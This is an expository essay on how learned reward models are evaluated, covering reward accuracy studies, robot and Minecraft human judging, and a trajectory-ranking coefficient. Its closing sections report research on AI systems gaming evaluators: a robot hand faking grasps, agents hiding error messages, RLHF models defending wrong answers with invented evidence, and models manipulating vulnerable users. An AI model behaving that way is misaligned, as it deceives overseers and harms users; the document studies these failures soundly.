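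In a toy task by Ackermann and colleagues, the policy picks a point on a square and a very small network learns the reward. The network usually ranked pairs of points from the initial policy in the same order as the true reward. As training continued, its accuracy on the current policy's points fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then began to fall. The researchers did not measure this loss of accuracy in their language-model experiments, so the evidence for it there is indirect.

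Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on those the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight for a pair of answers is

w = (π(a₁)·π(a₂)) / (π₀(a₁)·π₀(a₂))

where π(a) is the probability that the current policy gives answer a, and π₀(a) is the probability before reinforcement learning. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the first answer and twice as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of 6. The method needs no new labels.

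On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gold reward model scored the policy's summary higher than a reference summary 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time with the paper's method, averaged over three runs.

The weights may not account for most of the improvement. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, so that it measures distance from a more recent policy. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights, because extreme weights make the fit unstable. They raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007. Their ablations do not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so it is unclear how much the weighting contributed.

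### Stronger links in robotics and personal preferences

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, found a much closer relationship between reward accuracy and policy performance, with a correlation of 0.83. Their reward models rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5 from a video of its whole attempt. The researchers measured the average error of these ratings on new videos by comparing them with the simulator's own record of progress, then trained policies on three simulated tasks.

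They then trained three policies on a physical robot arm. The first used rewards from their own 8-billion-parameter model, which had an average error of 0.67 points on a benchmark of real robot videos. The second used rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had an average error of 0.91. The third learned from a person who marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

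| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model trained the better policy on both tasks. This compares only two reward models, but the difference is large, and success here means the robot did what someone had asked.

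In simulation, policies trained with a learned reward model that output only success or failure did significantly worse than policies trained with one that rated progress, even though the simulator's own success-or-failure signal worked well. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that a useful progress reward is easier to learn than a useful success-or-failure reward.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a close link between reward model accuracy and policy quality, for language models. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from users whose wishes are on record. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that met the user's wishes and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer at least 4.3 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. For meeting the user's wishes, the answers written to do so got about 4.9 and the others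 about 1.5. The most accurate reward model was Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers. It was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

Ma and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark correlated significantly better with the results of best-of-N selection and PPO than its accuracy on earlier personalization benchmarks did. They graded these results by how well the answers met users' personal preferences, which is also what the benchmark tests. That is a fair way to choose a reward model for personal assistants, but it does not show that the benchmark would predict performance on other tasks.

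### Why the results differ

A correlation is easier to find when the reward models vary widely in quality. Lee and colleagues included partly trained reward models and one with no robot training, and Malik and colleagues' 113 models included some very poor ones. Shang and colleagues' models, by contrast, were all between 78% and 86% accurate. In Malik and colleagues' PPO results, the benchmark identified bad reward models but could not separate the decent ones. A developer choosing between two good reward models may therefore learn little from a correlation of 0.83 across a much wider range.

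Lee and colleagues' simulated reward models were also versions of a single model at different stages of training, so the more accurate ones were probably better in most respects. Wen and colleagues' ten models also shared a starting point and differed only in their labels. Reward models from different developers can be equally accurate but make entirely different mistakes.

The optimiser explains part of the difference. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results for the same reward models, and Malik and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction. Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged and picks among answers it generates. With 16 answers, as in Malik and colleagues' test, d is only about 1.4. Reinforcement learning can change the policy much more, so that it produces answers unlike any in the accuracy test.

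This suggests measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers, but the evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues built test sets from answers by the model they were optimising. For PPO the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error, and for best-of-N selection it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Using the right prompts seems to matter more. Replacing prompts with reworded ones steadily weakened the correlation for PPO, and Shang and colleagues got much worse predictions when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on their training prompts.

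Robot tasks are not generally safer, because Tien and colleagues' simulated robots failed with reward models that were more than 90% accurate. One difference is that Lee and colleagues started from policies that had already learned from demonstrations, while Tien and colleagues started from random weights. A policy that has learned from demonstrations probably stays closer to the behaviour in the reward model's training videos. The reward for a whole video also prevents a robot from collecting points repeatedly for a promising movement, which a reward for each step can allow.

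None of these studies varied all of these factors separately, so we can't say how much each one matters. The language models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, and the results may differ for the far larger ones that companies deploy.

### Who checks the gold reward model

A gold reward model is also learned from somebody's comparisons, so it can be wrong about what people want in all the ways that other learned rewards can. A policy can therefore get a high gold reward without doing what people want.

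In one example from Ackermann and colleagues' sample outputs, a person asks for help because the family dog seems to have eaten a bar of dark chocolate, and mentions that the dog is acting fine. The human-written reference summary, which is accurate but rather dramatic, got a gold score of −12.7. A summary from one of the trained models got a better score, −9.75, even though it misrepresented the post by saying both that the owner had left the chocolate out for the dog and that the dog was not acting normally. Ackermann and colleagues say that in this set-up they care more about the gold reward than about actual human preferences, which is reasonable when testing an algorithm.

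Shang and colleagues checked how far their results depended on ArmoRM by repeating the experiment for the smaller Llama model with a different gold model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Accuracy now predicted policy quality well, with a rank correlation of about 0.76, and the harm-aware version did better, at about 0.89. Part of the reason may be that five of the 13 reward models came from the same Skywork series as the new gold model. These five had five of the six highest accuracies, and the policies trained on them were the five best, whereas under ArmoRM those policies had ranked fifth to ninth. Among the other eight reward models, the rank correlation was only about 0.5. RM-Gemma was still the least accurate, and its policy fell from third to twelfth. The scores varied so much between runs that the exact order is uncertain, but a gold model can apparently favour policies trained on closely related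 reward models.

Shang and colleagues also had a GPT model compare each trained policy's answers with those of the original policy. With ArmoRM as the gold reward model, OffsetBias was the most accurate reward model and RM-Gemma the least. For the larger Llama model, the policy trained on OffsetBias came sixth by ArmoRM's scores and last in the GPT comparisons. The policy trained on RM-Gemma came first. The GPT comparisons did confirm the worst failure, since the smaller Llama model trained on InternLM2 won only 0.9% of them. Each win rate comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

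When Ackermann and colleagues replaced their gold model with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, ordinary PPO won 57.0% of comparisons and their method won 70.4%. GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final grades. The test therefore shows that the method works with a different teacher, but a flaw in that teacher's preferences would affect both training and grading. GPT-4.1 nano also slightly favoured whichever summary came first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as ties.

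A GPT judge is still a model trained partly on human approval. Malik and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using tasks with checkable answers, though this limits the kinds of question they can ask. Lee and colleagues also avoid it by using a physical robot, because anyone can see whether the monkey is on the towel.

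## Human judgement as the standard where no benchmark reward exists

People most need reward learning for tasks that nobody can score by formula. These tasks have no hidden score to check and no coded reward to measure the learned one against, so a person has to judge the agent's behaviour, or the learned reward, by inspecting it.

### Backflips judged from video

Christiano and colleagues wanted the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. They stated the goal in words, answered 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, and published a video of the result. The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. With another 800 comparisons, they taught the HalfCheetah to move forward while standing on one leg. They reported no score for either behaviour. HalfCheetah's usual reward is based on forward speed, however many legs it uses, so it would not have helped to judge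 the one-legged movement.

Anyone who watches the video can see that the robot does a backflip. This is direct evidence, without a reward formula, that the teachers got what they wanted. It is weaker evidence of how reliably the robot does it. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 14%.

Video also makes it hard to compare methods. According to OpenAI's post about the work, the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and found the resulting flip much less elegant than the one learned from feedback. I have no reason to doubt them, but they had spent an hour teaching the robot their own idea of a good flip before they judged the two.

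### Outside judges in the BASALT competition

The MineRL BASALT competitions used outside judges. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed the first one in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, partly because they distrusted the usual test environments, which can reveal the intended task. They cite an experiment in which an agent trained with a constant reward earned 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of an expert's return. They instead chose Minecraft, a building game in which players pursue many different goals, and supplied no reward function.

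Entrants had to build agents for four tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, building a pen beside a village house and getting a pair of animals into it, and building a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything. It is hard to write code that recognises a scenic picture or a matching style.

Each agent played in the same set of test worlds. A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents that had started in the same place, and decided which had done better. A rating system called TrueSkill treated each comparison as a match between players and estimated every agent's skill, along with the uncertainty in the estimate. For each task, the organisers then converted an agent's rating x into

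(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task. An agent's final score was its average over the four tasks. The minimum of 1 in the denominator prevents tiny differences from counting for a lot when all the agents are about equally bad.

The top three teams in 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth scored 0.05. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, think that repeating the evaluation could plausibly have changed the order of the top three. The winning team, KAIROS, came first because it scored 2.81 for waterfalls; its other three scores averaged about −0.05. Although people judged every video, the winner also depended on the formula for combining the task scores.

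In 2022 the organisers added two human experts and an agent that acted at random. These are some of the scores that Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better human expert | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Other human expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
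| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The scores are relative to whoever else took part, so GoUp's 0.73 is not comparable with the 0.67 that won the year before. Including humans and a random agent makes the other scores much easier to interpret, and the table shows that the best agent was still far behind a person on every task.

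The judges saw only the videos, so we can't tell from their verdicts whether an agent had learned a reward. GoUp combined image recognition with hand-written scripts for tasks such as building walls. KAIROS, which this time learned a reward from people's comparisons, finished just below the baseline but received a research prize for its approach.

### What the judging cost

The 2021 proposal estimated that judging would cost about $100 per submission. For 2022, *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3,049 usable comparisons cost $14,849 and took 65 paid workers about 273 hours. This is nearly $5 per comparison, or about $870 for each of the 17 players. The organisers discarded another 417 answers as low quality, which they identified mainly by reading the written justification each judge had to give.

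Many of the answers the organisers kept were draws, from 28% for caves to 44% for animal pens. The year before, 80% had been draws, though the organisers also changed how they recruited judges between the two years. A draw between two agents that both fail does little to help a researcher tell whether a small change was an improvement. Entrants in 2021 had this problem throughout the competition because the public leaderboard had too few comparisons to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one.

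The judges also answered more specific questions. GoUp's agent created waterfalls nearly as often as the human experts did, but the judges rated its choice of location and its pictures much lower. A test of whether a waterfall existed would have missed this. Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check the answers. It should do badly on every question except which player did the least harm, since an agent that achieves nothing is unlikely to damage a village.

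### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

BASALT evaluates agents, but someone who plans to reuse a learned reward needs to evaluate the reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose asking a person to rank some trajectories, which are recordings of behaviour, and checking whether the reward ranks them the same way. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

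(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)·(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Their example is a self-driving car with four possible outcomes, one of which is a gamble between two of the others:

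| Outcome | Return under the reward | Reward's ranking | Person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of a safe drive, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The person's ranking and the reward's ranking match on five pairs and differ on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the penalty for a crash were 100 instead of 50, the gamble would be worth −1 and the coefficient would be 1. If the penalty were exactly 90, the gamble and staying parked would tie under the reward, and the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91.

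The gamble exposes the fault. The reward ranks the safe drive, staying parked and the crash in the right order, so without the gamble its coefficient would have been perfect, even though it scores sending out a car that crashes one time in ten above leaving it parked.

When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the ranking accuracy minus one. The car's reward ranks 83% of the pairs correctly, which gives 0.67. The coefficient is therefore closely related to the accuracy scores used for language-model rewards and has some of the same weaknesses, but it compares whole trajectories. It is unaffected by potential shaping as long as the trajectories have the same starting conditions. Like the reward distances, it needs varied behaviour to compare. In a small gridworld about eating and drinking, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200, so a person may not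 have to rank many.

### The Lunar Lander study

In a first user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for that gridworld. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficients came from the task's own score rather than from human judgement.

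In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), one of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, and chose the better clip in each pair. Another 11 practitioners then tried to set the eight weights of a reward function to match these preferences. All of them could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

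The researchers trained new agents on each participant's final reward and counted how often they landed on the pad. The average success rate was 63% for participants who had seen the coefficient and 20% for those who had not, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant. But the groups were very small. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what five participants would produce if one person's reward always worked and the other four rewards never did. The participants who saw the coefficient also found the task less demanding, but they adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

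Since this is a lot of work, Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In Lunar Lander, agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual fitting method, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents trained on the game's own reward always succeeded. On Hopper, where the ratings came from several people, agents averaged a return of 1,011 with the new rewards, 991 with the usual method and 2,540 with the coded reward. The first two returns are close to the 1,000 that agents earned with a constant reward in the experiment cited in the BASALT proposal. The set-ups differ, but I would want to see a constant reward tested here before concluding that either method had taught the robot to hop.

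They also trained racing agents to drive aggressively or timidly in the video game Gran Turismo 7. No single score captures a driving style, so they counted collisions, departures from the track and attempts to overtake, and recorded finishing places. Agents trained to be timid collided, left the track and tried to overtake less often than agents trained on the default reward, and they finished further back, as expected. But the researchers had used behavioural indicators like these to label the training pairs. The test therefore shows that the method recovered the indicators, but it does not show whether a spectator would call the driving timid.

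### Grading the reward without training a policy

A September 2026 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues uses the coefficient as its main measure of success. Their method has language models propose the features of a reward function, then learns the weights from comparisons of imagined trajectories. They grade a reward by using it to rank 500 simulated trajectories and comparing that ranking with the one produced by a coded reward. On one insulin-dosing objective, described in the kind of document a careful person might write, their method scored 0.85, while a reward function written directly by a language model scored 0.27.

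They decline to grade the rewards by the performance of trained policies, for several reasons. Training any policy in their environments is resource-intensive, and finding the best one is intractable because the tasks are long and the states continuous. A policy's return also depends only on the behaviour that the reward ranks highest, while the coefficient reflects its ranking of all behaviours. They also say they aimed to produce aligned rewards "rather than reward functions that can train policies."

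These are good reasons for using the coefficient, but a reward that ranks trajectories well can still train a bad policy. Suppose a learned reward ranks 499 of the 500 trajectories correctly but puts the worst one at the top. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is 0.992, yet maximising this reward would push a policy towards the worst trajectory in the set. Mistakes at the top of the ranking matter more for training because the policy is pushed towards the trajectories with the highest reward, but the coefficient gives them the same weight as mistakes in the middle.

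The problem also occurs in practice. Tien and colleagues' reward for a reaching arm was accurate enough to give a coefficient of about 0.93, assuming no ties, but the arm usually failed. A prize-winning team in the 2021 BASALT competition trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. According to Shah and colleagues, the model did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of its entry. To save time, the team had labelled the clips automatically, always preferring human play to the agent's and later clips to earlier ones. A model can predict such labels by recognising human play, without learning much about the task.

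Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that the coefficient is a strong measure when the set of trajectories is large and diverse enough. Their trajectories came from policies at various stages of training on the coded reward, so they cover a range of good and bad behaviour, but they probably leave out the strange behaviour that a policy would discover by exploiting errors in the learned reward. An easy partial remedy would be to train even one policy on the learned reward, add its trajectories to the set, and recalculate the coefficient.

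### When the judge cannot see enough

All of these methods assume that people approve of the right things. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal for BASALT that judges might overlook what matters or give too much weight to what doesn't. The organisers did not consider this a serious problem for a competition, where entrants are supposed to please the judges, but they noted that it would matter in real applications. Muslimani and colleagues similarly warn that the coefficient can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

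For example, a simulated robot hand fooled its evaluators by hovering between the camera and the object, which made it appear to grasp the object. A reward that ranked these fake grasps above obvious misses would have matched the evaluators' judgements perfectly, with a coefficient of 1.

In 2024, Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed such cases mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that an evaluator who sees only part of what happens forms a belief about the rest, and compares behaviours by their believed returns. On average, for any policy,

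believed return = true return + overestimate − underestimate

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest agent has a true return of 5 and the evaluator judges it correctly. Another agent hides its error messages. Its true return is 3, but the evaluator believes it is 7 and so prefers this agent. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

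The evaluator can also underestimate good work. Suppose an agent installs everything quietly and earns a true return of 5, but the evaluator underestimates it by 2 because the log is short. Another agent earns a true return of only 4 because it wastes effort printing a detailed log, but the evaluator sees all of its work and prefers it by 4 to 3, a problem called overjustification.

They prove that if the policy with the highest believed return is not truly the best, it must show at least one of these faults compared with an optimal policy. This follows from the equation because the preferred policy has a lower true return but at least as high a believed return, so the evaluator must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The result assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. If researchers know what the evaluator can see and how the evaluator forms beliefs,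 they can sometimes work out the true returns from the evaluator's feedback, but in other cases no amount of feedback is enough.

### Approval against correctness

Measuring how often people approve wrong answers requires tasks with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used two in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also from 2024. In one, a language model answered questions about long passages, and in the other it wrote computer programs. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their decisions with the answer key.

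After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, so a researcher who measured only approval would have reported an improvement. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' tests. Nobody had trained the models to mislead people. With a longer time limit, the evaluators would presumably have caught more of the errors, but short judgements are normal in this kind of work. The BASALT judges, for example, spent about five minutes on each comparison.

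In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. This would be easy to miss in a human evaluation, because more than a third of random samples of 50 users would include no vulnerable ones.

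One possible remedy is to ask for the judgement later. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues had evaluators give feedback on a model's advice after seeing the simulated outcome of following it. For example, a shopper who is pleased to hear that a product has a certain feature may change their mind on finding that it doesn't. Across shopping, restaurant and course recommendations, models trained on this delayed feedback served users substantially better than models trained on immediate reactions. The method would be harder to apply to advice whose effects are difficult to simulate or take years to appear.
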